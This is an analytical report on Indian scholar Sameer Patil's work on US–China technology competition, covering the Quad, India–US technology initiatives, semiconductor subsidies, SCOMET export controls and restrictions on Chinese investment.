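# Sameer Patil on India, AI governance and US–China technology competition

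## Who Sameer Patil is and how he sees the US–China technology contest

Sameer Patil is an Indian scholar of technology and national security. He directs the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, and works from its Mumbai office. His ORF profile lists cybersecurity, counter-terrorism and regional security among his subjects. He came to them through government work at the National Security Council Secretariat, in the Prime Minister's Office, where he handled the counter-terrorism, regional security and Kashmir desks. He also took part in the first rounds of the intelligence dialogues that India held with the United States and Britain after the 2008 Mumbai attacks. He was later a fellow at Gateway House, a foreign-policy think tank, when he published *Securing India in the Cyber Era* (2022), a short book on the geopolitics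 of cyberspace and India's defences in it.

Patil writes about the contest between the United States and China over critical and emerging technologies, which governments treat as vital to security and growth. These include AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and advanced telecoms. The two countries compete to build these technologies, sell them to the rest of the world and set the technical standards. India has interests on both sides. It has close defence and technology ties with the United States. It has an unresolved border dispute with China, but depends on it for electronic components, rare-earth magnets, solar cells and the ingredients of its medicines.

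Patil has written about the US–China technology contest mostly with co-authors, so a given text may not reflect his view alone. The fullest statement of his view is "Democracy, Technology, Geopolitics", an essay with Vivek Mishra that the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) published in April 2022 in Samir Saran and Anahita Khanna's collection *Raisina Files*. With Prithvi Gupta, then a junior fellow at ORF, he wrote two papers on Chinese technology exports, *The Digital Silk Road in the Indo-Pacific* (2024) and *The Digital Silk Road and Smart City Networks in the Indo-Pacific* (2025). He wrote "Moving Horizons" (June 2024), a framework for regulating AI, with Samir Saran and Anulekha Nandi. He is the sole author of a 2025 chapter and of several shorter pieces on technology partnerships: "Tech collaboration between democracies", which ORF published on 15 September 2022; a chapter on defence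 technology in Clingendael's *Strategic tech cooperation* (2023), a Dutch volume on India and the European Union; and *Shaping the Israel-India-US defense technology partnership*, which proposes a joint venture of three "tech-savvy democracies".

Two more terms come up throughout. The Global South usually means the developing and emerging economies of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, for which India often claims to speak. Strategic autonomy is India's policy of keeping its foreign-policy choices independent of any bloc. In practice, according to Tekwani and Sampath (2025) in *India’s Strategic Ascent*, India deals with rival powers at the same time and aligns with none of them. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India’s Strategic Autonomy and the Politics of Distance from the West*, traces the phrase to Shyam Saran, India's foreign secretary from 2004 to 2006, who introduced it to reassure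 critics at home that a nuclear agreement with Washington would not restrict India's choices.

### The argument of the 2022 essay

Patil and Mishra begin by claiming that technology now shapes which states align with each other, and they give three examples. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, proposed a "D-10" of ten democracies that would build an alternative supply chain for 5G equipment. The Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) agreed in March 2021 to explore cooperation on 5G. Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed a "T-12" of techno-democracies (democracies with advanced technology sectors).

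Two of those three were only proposals. As late as September 2021, *Unite technodemocracies* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that the techno-democracies still had no forum to coordinate in. So the cases show that people wanted alignment around technology, but not that it had happened. Patil and Mishra also see technology driving states apart. They count the United States among the countries turning inward, and list export controls as one of the tools.

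They argue that democracies face danger from both authoritarian states bent on technological supremacy and large technology companies that aren't accountable to anyone in the countries where they operate. They devote a good deal of the essay to the companies. Social media platforms, they say, ignore national jurisdictions, spread misinformation and behave according to their American, Western or Chinese roots, which some people see as foreign interference. As evidence, they list governments that have acted against platforms. Nigeria banned Twitter in June 2021, Australia made its News Media Bargaining Code, and India introduced new rules for online intermediaries after repeated clashes with platforms over taking down content.

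This evidence is weaker than it looks. The essay's only source for India's disputes is an earlier commentary by Patil, "Big Tech: The phony knight of democracy". Nigeria's ban came after Twitter froze the president's account, according to the headline in the essay's endnote. A government that punishes a company for moderating its president is an odd example of democratic accountability for platforms. A dispute over a takedown order can mean that a company is flouting the law or that a government is trying to suppress speech it dislikes, and Patil and Mishra consider only the first possibility.

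They then turn to digital sovereignty, which they define as a state's ability to run its digital life on homegrown technology and depend less on others. The United States and China, they write, represent alternative models of it. They explain the Chinese model through the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which, in their summary, obliges Chinese companies to share information with the intelligence agencies. Since those companies work abroad, they argue, the law also affects other countries' digital sovereignty. Patil's later paper with Gupta quotes the statute, whose wording is broader and vaguer than that summary. It says organisations and citizens must "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". Patil and Gupta infer from this a duty to hand over user data, which is a reasonable inference about what Beijing could demand but doesn't show how often it has done so.

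Patil and Mishra don't describe the American model, beyond mentioning Washington's attempt to keep Huawei out of next-generation networks. The omission matters for India because the essay uses sovereignty in two ways. It treats national sovereignty as something democracies should defend against platforms, but when discussing China it treats sovereignty as a restrictive idea that autocrats have stretched to suit themselves. India wants homegrown technology and less dependence on foreigners, so it meets the essay's definition of digital sovereignty about as well as any country, but Patil and Mishra never say which model it follows or whether it has a third.

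The best-supported step in Patil and Mishra's argument concerns digital authoritarianism, which Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole defined for Brookings in 2019 as authoritarian governments' use of digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. Patil and Mishra's domestic example is Xinjiang, where the Chinese Communist Party has drawn on companies such as Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii to target the Uyghur minority with facial recognition, AI and genetic testing. They also assert that China's cyber capabilities have let it interfere in other states' political systems, but they give no case or source. Nor do they give an example when they say that authoritarian regimes have strengthened their collaboration with one another.

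The essay's urgency depends on the claim that democracies "no longer enjoy a lead in many digital technologies". Patil and Mishra don't say which technologies, or by what measure. The endnote cites one source, Patil's own 2021 paper for Gateway House on bringing India into US–Israeli defence cooperation.

The 2024 paper with Gupta reports that the American share of world high-technology exports fell from 21 percent in 2007 to 9.4 percent in 2021, while China's rose from 20.3 to 33.4 percent. But these shares mix classifications, because the American figures come from the US Census Bureau's category of "advanced technology products", the Chinese ones from a different database, and the world total from the World Bank. They also cover only one democracy, though the claim was about democracies in general, and exports measure where goods ship from, not who leads in the technology inside them.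 The figures for single industries are stronger evidence. Patil and Gupta put Huawei and ZTE at 29 and 11 percent of global 5G revenues, and they report that HMN Technologies, formerly Huawei's undersea cable business, went from 7 percent of the world's cable projects in 2012 to 20 percent in 2019. A narrower version of the claim, about telecom equipment and infrastructure, would be well supported.

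Patil and Mishra conclude that democracies need a "coalition of the like-minded and willing". Its members would share more data, develop common standards and help one another with new technologies. Western democracies, however large their lead, would have to cede space to the others so that everyone benefits. This condition is the most distinctively Indian part of the essay and the least developed. Ceding space could mean giving other democracies a place in discussions, a say over standards or access to technology through transfers, and these would require very different concessions from Western governments.

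The like-minded countries also agree less than the essay supposes. Patil and Mishra say that the coalition's members share basic concerns about privacy, surveillance and disinformation. *The Next Step for Quad*, a Hindustan Times article from December 2020, had already pointed out that the European Union wanted heavy regulation to protect users' data, the United States wanted room for its companies to grow, and India was considering rules to keep data inside the country. Such rules would fairly soon conflict with the coalition's first task, which is to share data.

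### What the Digital Silk Road papers add

In their two papers, Patil and Gupta test part of the argument on the cables and cameras of the Digital Silk Road, the digital arm of China's Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure. Chinese firms, backed by state bank loans, offer networks and surveillance systems at prices that Western competitors don't match. Patil and Gupta count about 40 countries with digital agreements, 24 of them in the Indo-Pacific, and nearly $23 billion in Chinese money for those 24 between 2017 and 2022. They see this as a deliberate strategy: overseas revenue builds up China's technology base at home, Chinese standards spread with Chinese equipment, and whoever owns the cables may be able to read the traffic.

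They concede that most of the agreements are memoranda of understanding rather than working projects. This partly supports Cheng and Zeng (2023), who argue in *“Digital Silk Road” as a Slogan Instead of a Grand Strategy* that the label is a vague political slogan that grew out of struggles among Chinese domestic actors. Both accounts could be partly right, because a cable can create dependence whether or not Beijing planned it as part of a grand strategy.

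The data also fit poorly with a division of the world into two camps. South Korea, which the 2022 essay lists among America's Indo-Pacific partners, appears in Patil and Gupta's list of Digital Silk Road countries, with $1.23 billion. In their table of cameras made by the Chinese firms Hikvision and Dahua, India ranks third in the region with about 214,000, behind Vietnam and South Korea. In March 2021, the Indian government said its institutions had around a million Chinese cameras and admitted that video from them could end up on servers abroad. Democracies, like other buyers, bought this equipment because it was cheap.

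By September 2025 the picture had become less stark. Patil and Gupta still hold that China's smart-city exports create dependence, but they call the overall results "mixed". Malaysia had paused part of a Huawei AI project, and the Philippines was looking for other suppliers. They expect an evolving balance between Chinese-led projects and the alternatives, with no single dominant actor. That is some distance from the two "axes of power" with which the 2022 essay closed, one of them China and the other a coalition under American leadership. (The co-author had changed too, so the shift may not be all Patil's.)

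### Two camps or three paths

Constantino Xavier, of the Centre for Social and Economic Progress in New Delhi, covers much of the same ground in a 2026 brief, *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, which sketches three paths for India. On the democratic path, India leads alongside other open societies and promotes technology that protects privacy and is accountable to the public. On the agnostic path, it stays non-aligned, mixes regulatory models, keeps its options open between blocs and ignores the ideological side of the contest. On the authoritarian path, it joins China and Russia in putting state control ahead of privacy.

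Patil and Mishra's framework leaves no room for the middle path and makes the third path nearly unthinkable, because it places a country according to whether it is a democracy. Xavier thinks India chooses its place and could choose differently, though he sees it as firmly in the democratic camp for now. His evidence includes the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling that privacy is a fundamental right and the data protection law that Parliament passed in 2023 after nearly six years of consultation. Patil would probably agree with him on those points.

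But Xavier also lists counter-evidence. India is among the countries that most often order internet shutdowns. It has at times sided with China and Russia in negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention. And in Xavier's judgment, parts of its regulation of large platforms favour the government's access to data over accountability and privacy. This last point challenges the 2022 essay, which presents India's quarrels with the platforms only as a democracy defending itself. If Xavier is right, some of those measures are reasons to doubt India's direction.

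### Whether the coalition fits with strategic autonomy

The 2022 essay places India in a US-led coalition but doesn't mention strategic autonomy or India's reliance on Russian arms, though it came out two months after Russia invaded Ukraine and discusses the war. Patil's other work suggests a reasonable way to reconcile the coalition with strategic autonomy. In the 2025 report, Patil and Gupta write that the connectivity contest is "as much about strategic autonomy as about economics", referring to countries looking for suppliers other than China. On this view, the threat to India's freedom of action is dependence on Chinese equipment, and working with other democracies helps reduce that dependence.

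Raja Mohan complains that Indians invoke strategic autonomy only against closeness to Washington, and treat their far deeper dependence on Chinese inputs as a mere economic weakness. Patil's work with Gupta is an exception. The coalition's form also helps, since a group of the "willing" carries no treaty obligations. A member could join a project on telecom standards and stay out of a sanctions policy. This is close to how India already behaves. Miller's *India, the United States, and Democratic Values in the International Order* summarises research by Kate Sullivan de Estrada, which finds that India is deepening practical cooperation with the United States while resisting any binding commitment.

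Patil accepts a wider range of partners than the language of democracies implies. In *Uncharted Territories* (2024), he and Prateek Tripathi argue for cooperation on advanced technology with the United Arab Emirates, which is a monarchy. This suggests that he judges partners by whether they are useful and don't threaten India, with democracy a strong preference rather than a requirement. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has been similarly flexible. In a speech that The Statesman reported, he called for cooperation among democracies and market economies that are "comfortable working with each other".

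This answer, though, does not address pressure from the United States. Patil and Mishra wrote their 2022 essay while the Biden administration was courting partners in the Indo-Pacific. By 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw it, Vice President JD Vance was offering a plainly transactional bargain in which countries would have to choose between American and Chinese technology, with rewards for those that made concessions. That August, the United States raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. The 2022 essay observes that countries exploit one another's dependence on technology, but it offers no advice for coalition members whose leading power does this to them. Patil and Gupta's 2025 report, published a month after the tariff increase, explains well the "power to hurt" that comes from controlling what others rely on, but all its examples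 are Chinese.

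## The Quad and India–US technology cooperation

The coalition of democracies that Patil and Mishra called for in 2022 doesn't exist as an organisation. India does belong to the Quad and has several technology initiatives with the United States. None of these is based on a treaty, so their value depends on how committed their members are in a given year. That made them vulnerable in 2025, when India and the United States fell out over tariffs.

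### How the Quad works

The Quad has no secretariat, and its governments can't compel one another to act. Leaders or foreign ministers meet, issue a joint statement and leave the work to officials in working groups. Kristi Govella, a specialist in Japanese politics at Oxford, describes the Quad's technology work in Manantan, Govella and colleagues (2025), a volume from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu. At their first summit, in March 2021, the four leaders created a working group on critical and emerging technologies. It covers technical standards, mobile networks, supply chains, AI and biotechnology.

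Much of the Quad's output on technology consists of statements of principle. The 2023 principles on technology standards, for example, support standards that industry and other interested parties write by consensus. This implicitly sets them against China's approach, which gives the government a larger role, but a member that ignored them would face no penalty. In 2022 the four governments made a somewhat firmer commitment by signing a memorandum on finding alternatives to Chinese 5G suppliers. The next year they announced a first Pacific deployment, in Palau, of Open RAN (a design that lets a mobile network mix equipment from different makers). In September 2024 they agreed on a contingency network for disruptions to the semiconductor supply chain. In July 2025 their foreign ministers added a critical minerals initiative, which aims to reduce reliance on any single supplier, in practice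 China.

Govella also points out that cooperation inside the Quad is often bilateral or trilateral. In AI research, Australia, India and Japan each have strong ties with the United States and much weaker ones with each other. If the same is true of technology more widely, the Quad depends heavily on three relationships with Washington, and a quarrel in one of them can delay cooperation among all four countries.

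India was due to host the Quad leaders' summit in 2025, but the tariff dispute prevented it. Foreign ministers kept meeting, and in New Delhi in May 2026 they announced further plans on critical technologies and supply chains, according to ANI's *Quad unveils new push on critical minerals, AI, energy security* (2026). The leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026. It was their first in-person meeting since September 2024, according to Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026).

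The main technology announcement came from the foreign ministers, who had met in Atlanta on 31 October. Jha (2026) reported in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* that they promised more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific, but didn't say who would pay what or how they would distribute the money. Patil and Gupta's total for Chinese digital money in the region is about 270 times as much. The two sums cover different things, but if governments buy on price, as they did with Chinese cameras, $85 million won't change many decisions.

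The ministers also announced a business leaders' forum and promised to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware. The Quad had already mapped its vulnerabilities in chips, by Govella's account, so part of this work is not new. In Manila, the leaders endorsed the AI fund, which they call the "Super Intelligence Accelerator", and scheduled the forum for early 2027. According to a footnote in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan.

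Business Standard judged in its editorial *Quad summit reassures India but leaves its strategic role uncertain* (2026) that most of the Manila announcements referred to projects already under way. It called the Quad a tactical instrument for the United States and noted that Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen two days later. This assessment seems about right, though the newspaper also acknowledged that India could take some comfort from the summit happening at all. The next summit should be in New Delhi, but it had no date as of mid-November.

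### From iCET to Pax Silica

India's direct technology ties with the United States go deeper. President Biden and Prime Minister Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in Tokyo in May 2022, on the sidelines of a Quad summit, and their governments launched it in January 2023. It covers chips, AI, quantum computing, space, biotechnology and defence. Ray's ORF brief *India-U.S. Technology Ties* (2024) presents iCET as the result of a decade's effort to make India an emerging technology power as well as a receiver of other countries' technology. In *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, Chaudhuri (2023) warned readers not to expect a single deal, because the initiative consists of many separate streams of cooperation.

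iCET, the India–US technology initiative, is unusual because the two countries' national security councils lead it and the foreign ministries support them. Council officials are close enough to the leaders to press other departments to act faster. Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, give the example of Micron, an American chipmaker that was planning a plant in Gujarat. India settled a tax agreement with the company in under six months, when comparable agreements can take six years.

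Chaudhuri and Bhandari conclude that iCET was producing results. They are well informed but not detached, since they describe themselves as participants of a sort in the circle around the initiative. They measure progress against official joint statements, which they admit officials have reason to "pad". They also say they can't tell whether older projects would have advanced without iCET. The Micron case therefore shows that political backing can speed up Indian bureaucracy, but it remains unclear how much of the other progress iCET caused.

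They also found that the two sides wanted different things. Some people in Washington asked whether India could help the United States win its technology race with China, while India mainly wanted economic development and manufacturing. These aims are compatible as long as Washington sees building up Indian industry as a way to weaken China's position, but less compatible once it sees Indian factories as competition, as it later did.

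During Modi's visit to the United States in February 2025, the two governments announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), a successor to iCET. Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group* describes it as building on iCET's momentum under the new administration. The two countries also opened trade negotiations that month. By August the United States had raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent, while the technology partnership continued.

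India joined Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on trusted AI and technology supply chains, in February 2026, two months after its launch. That month, the two governments also agreed on a framework for a trade deal. India would cut tariffs on all American industrial goods, and the United States would charge an 18 percent tariff on specified Indian goods, according to EconoTimes' *India-U.S. Trade Deal Nears Completion, Jaishankar Says, With No Date* (2026). The timing suggests that relations were improving generally, but it doesn't show that either side traded one agreement for the other.

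The thaw was incomplete. In June, The Week's *US, India on cusp of trade deal* (2026) reported that US Supreme Court rulings on tariffs, and the broad new tariffs that followed, had unsettled the terms. The Hitavada's *US proposes 25% tariffs on India* (2026) reports that on 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods, or 17 percent if India signs a deal. Japan, India's Quad partner, would face a 15 percent tariff. The US justified the proposal by citing India's trade surpluses in pharmaceuticals, steel and information and communications technology (ICT) goods as signs of dependence on Indian manufacturing.

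This reasoning is awkward for anyone who sees India as a trusted alternative to China. Pax Silica and the Quad's supply-chain work are based on the assumption that democracies benefit from relying on Indian electronics, but the Trade Representative listed that reliance as part of a complaint. The United States accused India of policies that create overcapacity less than four weeks after the Quad's foreign ministers had jointly criticised such policies in Atlanta. India rejected the charge and said it wanted an early deal, according to The New Indian Express' *25% proposed US tariffs* (2026). Hearings on the proposal will open on 25 January 2027. As of early December 2026, India was part of Washington's technology initiatives but still had no signed trade agreement with the United States.

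### What Patil wants from these partnerships

Patil discusses iCET only briefly in his available texts, although he once worked at the National Security Council Secretariat, which runs it on the Indian side. In his 2025 chapter in the Pacific Forum volume, he gives it one sentence, writing that the two countries have brought their AI innovators together, partly to work on social problems. He lists it alongside similar arrangements with Britain, Australia, Japan and Israel. He sees the United States as the most important of India's several technology partners. The chapter's recommendations concern what India should do in its own region.

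Patil argues that India is a bridge between the Global North and South and should use that position to lead a regional dialogue on critical and emerging technologies. He cites its seat in the Quad and its close ties with countries such as Singapore, Vietnam and South Korea. The participants would pick a few technologies and discuss research, investment, regulation and training for each. They would also share their national priorities and work out where these fit in the wider push to depend less on China. India would bring the Global South's perspective. The aim is "minimum alignment on tech priorities", which Patil calls imperative because "adversarial regimes" challenge countries that want a rules-based order.

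The first step of this plan, a dialogue, would be useful even if it only produced an accepted list of critical technologies. Officials and experts from the Quad countries, Singapore and the Philippines agreed that the Indo-Pacific lacks one when they met for two days in October 2024, and the volume grew out of that meeting.

"Minimum alignment" is harder to assess because Patil doesn't define it. It could mean a shared list of important technologies and some joint training, which most governments in the region could accept. It could also mean agreeing on which suppliers to exclude, as his mention of adversarial regimes suggests. Vietnam and South Korea, two of the three partners he names, would then have to turn away from Chinese equipment, such as cameras, that they buy in large amounts.

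Patil next proposes harmonising rules. Indo-Pacific countries regulate technology very differently, and he wants at least some common ground on policies for diversifying supply chains, norms for reporting cyber incidents, and standards for certain technologies. He adds that common rules should respect local contexts and national sensitivities.

Incident reporting looks the most achievable. Governments could agree on what a company must report after an attack, and how soon, without settling anything about China. Agreement on supply chains looks harder, because India and several of its neighbours are competing for the factories that leave China. According to the Pacific Forum volume, some Southeast Asian policymakers hope to turn their countries into alternative production hubs for chips. India would be chairing talks among its competitors. Patil credits it with "consensus-making abilities"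 but gives no example of India using them on an issue where its own industry had so much at stake.

His recommendations also leave out the tariff dispute, though the volume came out in November 2025, three months after the 50 percent tariff. This is a serious gap because part of India's appeal as a convener is its access to Washington, and in 2025 that access wasn't enough to bring the American president to a summit in New Delhi.

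### The Israel–India–US proposal

Patil's most detailed plan for a partnership is an earlier and much narrower one, for defence technology cooperation between Israel, India and the United States. He proposed it in a piece he wrote at Gateway House before India hosted the G20 in 2023. The partnership would centre on a start-up corridor linking Tel Aviv, Silicon Valley and Bengaluru, and begin with eight technologies: quantum science, AI, drones, blockchain, autonomy and robotics, 5G and 6G, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and advanced batteries.

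The three defence innovation agencies would start formal talks and then set up joint research programmes. A seed fund, perhaps with a multi-year commitment from each country, would pay for ideas too early to demonstrate. Teams from the three countries would compete in hackathons on problems set by their militaries, and leading technical universities would hold academic exchanges.

Patil argues that no country can now develop these technologies well on its own, and that sharing costs makes sense after the pandemic strained budgets. He builds on India's existing relationships with Israel and the United States. Israel sells India about $1 billion of arms a year, and the two countries developed the Barak-8 missile defence system together. Indian firms already supply Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

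Patil concedes that India is at an early stage in AI and quantum science, while the United States and Israel are well ahead. In return, he says, India mainly offers access to its defence market. The trade is reasonable, but its terms are crucial, and he doesn't discuss who would own what the start-ups invent. If the American and Israeli partners kept the intellectual property, India would buy more technology from the corridor than it developed there, which is the dependence he wants to reduce.

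Under iCET, India and the United States created INDUS-X, a programme that connects their defence start-ups and is similar to the India–US half of Patil's idea. Chaudhuri and Bhandari mention its third summit, held in Palo Alto in September 2024, and joint defence challenges that resemble Patil's hackathons. Nothing shows that his proposal influenced INDUS-X, but the programme's existence suggests that the plan was practical and that two governments could start without a third.

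### Doubts about the Quad

Kate Sullivan de Estrada, a scholar of Indian foreign policy at Oxford, argues that India resists turning the Quad into a security community, a group of states that share an identity and trust each other enough to rule out war among themselves. If she is right, some of the reluctance to deepen the Quad comes from New Delhi, and anyone planning for India to lead the region towards closer alignment misjudges what India wants.

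The chapter doesn't address her argument, but it contains a fair answer to part of it, because "minimum" alignment on technology doesn't require a common identity. Two countries can give companies the same deadline for reporting a cyberattack even if they disagree on other matters. The objection is stronger against the 2022 essay with Mishra, which bases its coalition on concerns that democracies supposedly share. It also applies to more ambitious harmonisation, since common rules on supply chains would limit choices that India guards closely.

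The other doubt comes from Southeast Asia. Mark Bryan Manantan, the volume's editor, writes in his summary of the 2024 meeting that scepticism of the Quad remains high there. Policy elites worry that its unstated aim of counterbalancing China could destabilise the region. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has long disliked the Quad's talk of "like-mindedness", which it takes as a demand to choose sides. Many Southeast Asian governments see China less as a threat than as a chance to develop their digital economies. The US State Department funded the project, so its contributors had no obvious reason to exaggerate the distrust. Govella is more hopeful and thinks many governments in the region have gradually become more willing to work with the Quad where they benefit from it.

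Patil's reply is indirect. He wants India to convene the dialogue, and India can speak as a developing country, which the United States, Japan and Australia can't. He also offers things that Southeast Asian governments want, such as training in cybersecurity and AI. Yet he names Quad membership as one of India's qualifications for the role, and he writes of "like-minded partners" and "adversarial regimes", vocabulary that Manantan says puts ASEAN off. A government that distrusts the Quad could easily see an Indian-led dialogue on these terms as a Quad initiative.

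Govella's advice is more practical. She wants the Quad countries to lower the price of the equipment they recommend, place parts of the supply chain in Southeast Asia, and consult the region's governments while standards are still in draft, since a country is more likely to adopt a standard it helped write. Patil's dialogue could work well for that consultation if it took place before the rules were set. The Quad had already published its principles on technology standards in 2023.

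## Semiconductors, export controls and Chinese investment

Patil's 2025 chapter for Manantan and colleagues is mostly about India's domestic policies. On semiconductors, he writes that the government pays companies to make chips in India and restricts which technologies can be exported and who can invest in the country.

### How a chip is made

Engineers first design a chip's circuits, using software that simulates the chip and finds errors. A fabrication plant, or fab, then makes the chip on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects part of the design onto it, etches the pattern and repeats this for each layer. A finished wafer can hold hundreds or thousands of chips. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, then wires, encases and tests each one.

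The industry ranks chip factories by their "node", a figure in nanometres (nm). A smaller node generally means more circuitry in the same space. The chips that train large AI models are made at nodes of about 5nm or below, while cars and household appliances can use chips from much older nodes.

India is strongest in design because it has many chip engineers. The Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), a government background paper, reports that 75 Indian institutions had completed 211 designs for manufacture by April 2026. Fabs had made seven chips, some at nodes as advanced as 12nm, a node no Indian plant can yet produce. Most of India's new plants do packaging, the easiest stage to enter.

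### Patil's figures and the current ones

Patil dates the current policy to 2021, when India announced the India Semiconductor Mission, which runs the chip programme, and what he calls a US$24 billion Production-Linked Incentive Scheme. The government set aside only 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion) for chips, according to the Press Information Bureau, so Patil's figure probably includes incentives for other industries. In July 2026 the Cabinet approved a second programme, Semicon 2.0, with 1,275 billion rupees. Part of it will go to companies that make the machines, chemicals and gases that fabs need.

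Patil writes that the state pays 50 percent of the cost of a fab, though Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics to Start India's First Chip Fab with 90nm Technology* says "up to half". The government has also promised the plants preference in public purchasing. Patil thinks the interest of American and Taiwanese chipmakers suggests that India has made a commercial case for manufacturing there. But when the state covers up to half the cost and favours the product, their interest mainly shows that the subsidy is attractive. India will have made the commercial case once companies keep building without the subsidy.

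Patil also writes that India has approved "five such fabs", which is wrong. Of the plants he names, only Tata Electronics' at Dholera, in Gujarat, is a new fab. The Micron and CG Power plants at Sanand, also in Gujarat, and Tata's plant at Morigaon, in Assam, are packaging plants. He also lists the government's old Semiconductor Laboratory in Mohali, which India is modernising. The mistake may come from the newspaper article he cites, which refers to five approved "semiconductor units".

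Later in the chapter he counts ten approved projects worth $18.2 billion, which was correct at the time. The Week's *Modi govt’s strategic move* (2025) also reported ten projects that August, with investment of about 1.6 trillion rupees. The Cabinet has since approved two more, a fab for gallium nitride displays and a packaging plant. PMIndia's official release *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* lists the 12 projects, now worth over 1.64 trillion rupees, as one silicon fab, one silicon carbide chip fab, the display fab and nine packaging plants. Eight of Patil's ten projects were therefore for packaging.

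The three plants that the government counted as in commercial production in July 2026, which belong to Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi, also do packaging. By September the number had reached five, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). Even packaging has run late. In March 2024, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, promised a chip from Micron's plant by that December, according to The Pioneer's *First chip from Tata's Dholera plant will be out in December 2026* (2024). Micron began commercial production in February 2026, according to PMIndia.

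The Dholera plant, which Tata is building with the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip (PSMC), has not begun production. In November 2025 Patil wrote that it would start by December 2026, the date Vaishnaw had given 20 months earlier. The official date is now 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). On 3 December, Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) still described the plant as in "advanced stages of construction".

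Its first chips may also be simpler than expected. TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says the plant will mainly use the 90nm node at first. Tata Sons, the parent company, had named 28nm in its annual report. Tata Electronics replied that it had always planned to begin with 55nm and 90nm and add 28nm later. Patil expects the plant to make 3 billion chips a year for electric vehicles, high-power computers and telecoms, among other uses. Nodes from 28nm to 110nm suit many chips for cars and telecoms, but India will still have to import processors for advanced AI.

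### India's export controls

Patil groups export controls with investment screening and cybersecurity rules, and says that they protect Indian technology from Chinese cyberattacks and "predatory investments". Export controls do little against either, because they apply to what Indian companies send abroad. Elsewhere in the chapter, Patil correctly gives their main purpose as keeping sensitive technology from "rogue actors".

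India's export control list is called SCOMET, short for Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies. It covers arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, along with related software and know-how. Depending on the item, an exporter needs a licence or can't export it at all. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT) issues many of the licences. According to DGFT's *Handbook on India’s Strategic Trade Control System*, India published a first, shorter list in 1995 and the SCOMET list in 2001. Electronics fall in Category 8, where entry 8A3 covers certain integrated circuits.

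Patil notes that India offers companies no financial incentive to comply. The foreign ministry and NASSCOM, the software industry's association, still urge them to set up an internal compliance programme with physical and technical security, screening, audits and extensive records. Such a programme gives companies access to the Global Authorisation for Intra-Company Transfers, a single permit that replaces separate licences for sending many controlled items to affiliates abroad.

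A hypothetical chip designer in Bengaluru wants its subsidiary in Germany to test a controlled design. The steps below follow DGFT's *Amendment in Paragraph 2.79F in the Handbook of Procedures* (2022).

1. The company classifies the design files and know-how. They must fall in Category 8 and not appear on a list of exclusions. DGFT shortened that list in October 2024, as Sathianathan, Notani and colleagues (2024), in *SCOMET Update 2024*, explain, so more items now qualify. For an excluded item, the company needs an ordinary licence.
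2. It checks the destination. Germany is one of 41 approved countries. Taiwan isn't, so if a Taiwanese fab has to make the test chips, the company must ask for an exception.
3. It applies with proof that it owns the subsidiary, a service contract between the two, technical details and its compliance programme. It must also agree to inspections.
4. A group of officials from several ministries decides. If they agree, the permit lasts three years.
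5. The company then files end-user certificates and quarterly reports, and keeps its records for five years. If it learns that an item may have a military use, the permit no longer covers that item and the company must apply again.

If the German subsidiary later sends the technology to a customer in a third country, German export rules apply. India therefore relies partly on other governments' controls, which helps explain why it approves only some destinations. The omission of Taiwan is awkward because Tata gets its chip technology there and many Indian designers would have their chips made there.

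### The rule on Chinese investment

Foreign investors can enter much of the Indian economy without government approval, but since April 2020 India has required it for investors from any country with which it shares a land border. Patil writes that India tightened the measures after Indian and Chinese troops clashed in June 2020. The wording doesn't single out China, so the rule also applies to investors from Bangladesh, which Patil names as a partner in India's cyber diplomacy.

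Patil says India has "only partially relaxed" the restrictions, by approving certain Chinese investments in electronics manufacturing. These approvals leave the rule itself in place, so a Chinese component maker still can't count on getting permission, and the next government could refuse investments that this one allows.

The rule also has a drawback that Patil doesn't discuss. India's phone factories need components, many of which come from China. If India stops a Chinese supplier from building a factory there, the phone companies may import the same parts from the supplier's factory in China. India would then have less Chinese ownership but depend just as much on Chinese supplies, and would get none of the jobs or know-how. This is a good reason to approve investments in ordinary components while refusing those in telecom networks or sensitive data.

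### American and Chinese controls

India makes these choices inside a system that the United States largely built. Sandeep Bhardwaj, a historian based in Singapore, describes that system in *Geopolitical Limits of India's Semiconductor Ambitions* (The India Forum, 2024). During the Cold War, Washington helped Japan, South Korea and Taiwan develop electronics industries and denied advanced technology to its rivals. In 1996 it led 33 countries into the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. India joined in 2017. The other members are the 41 approved countries in the example above.

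In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. The rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. They didn't target India, and they gave it a chance to attract companies that wanted sites outside China.

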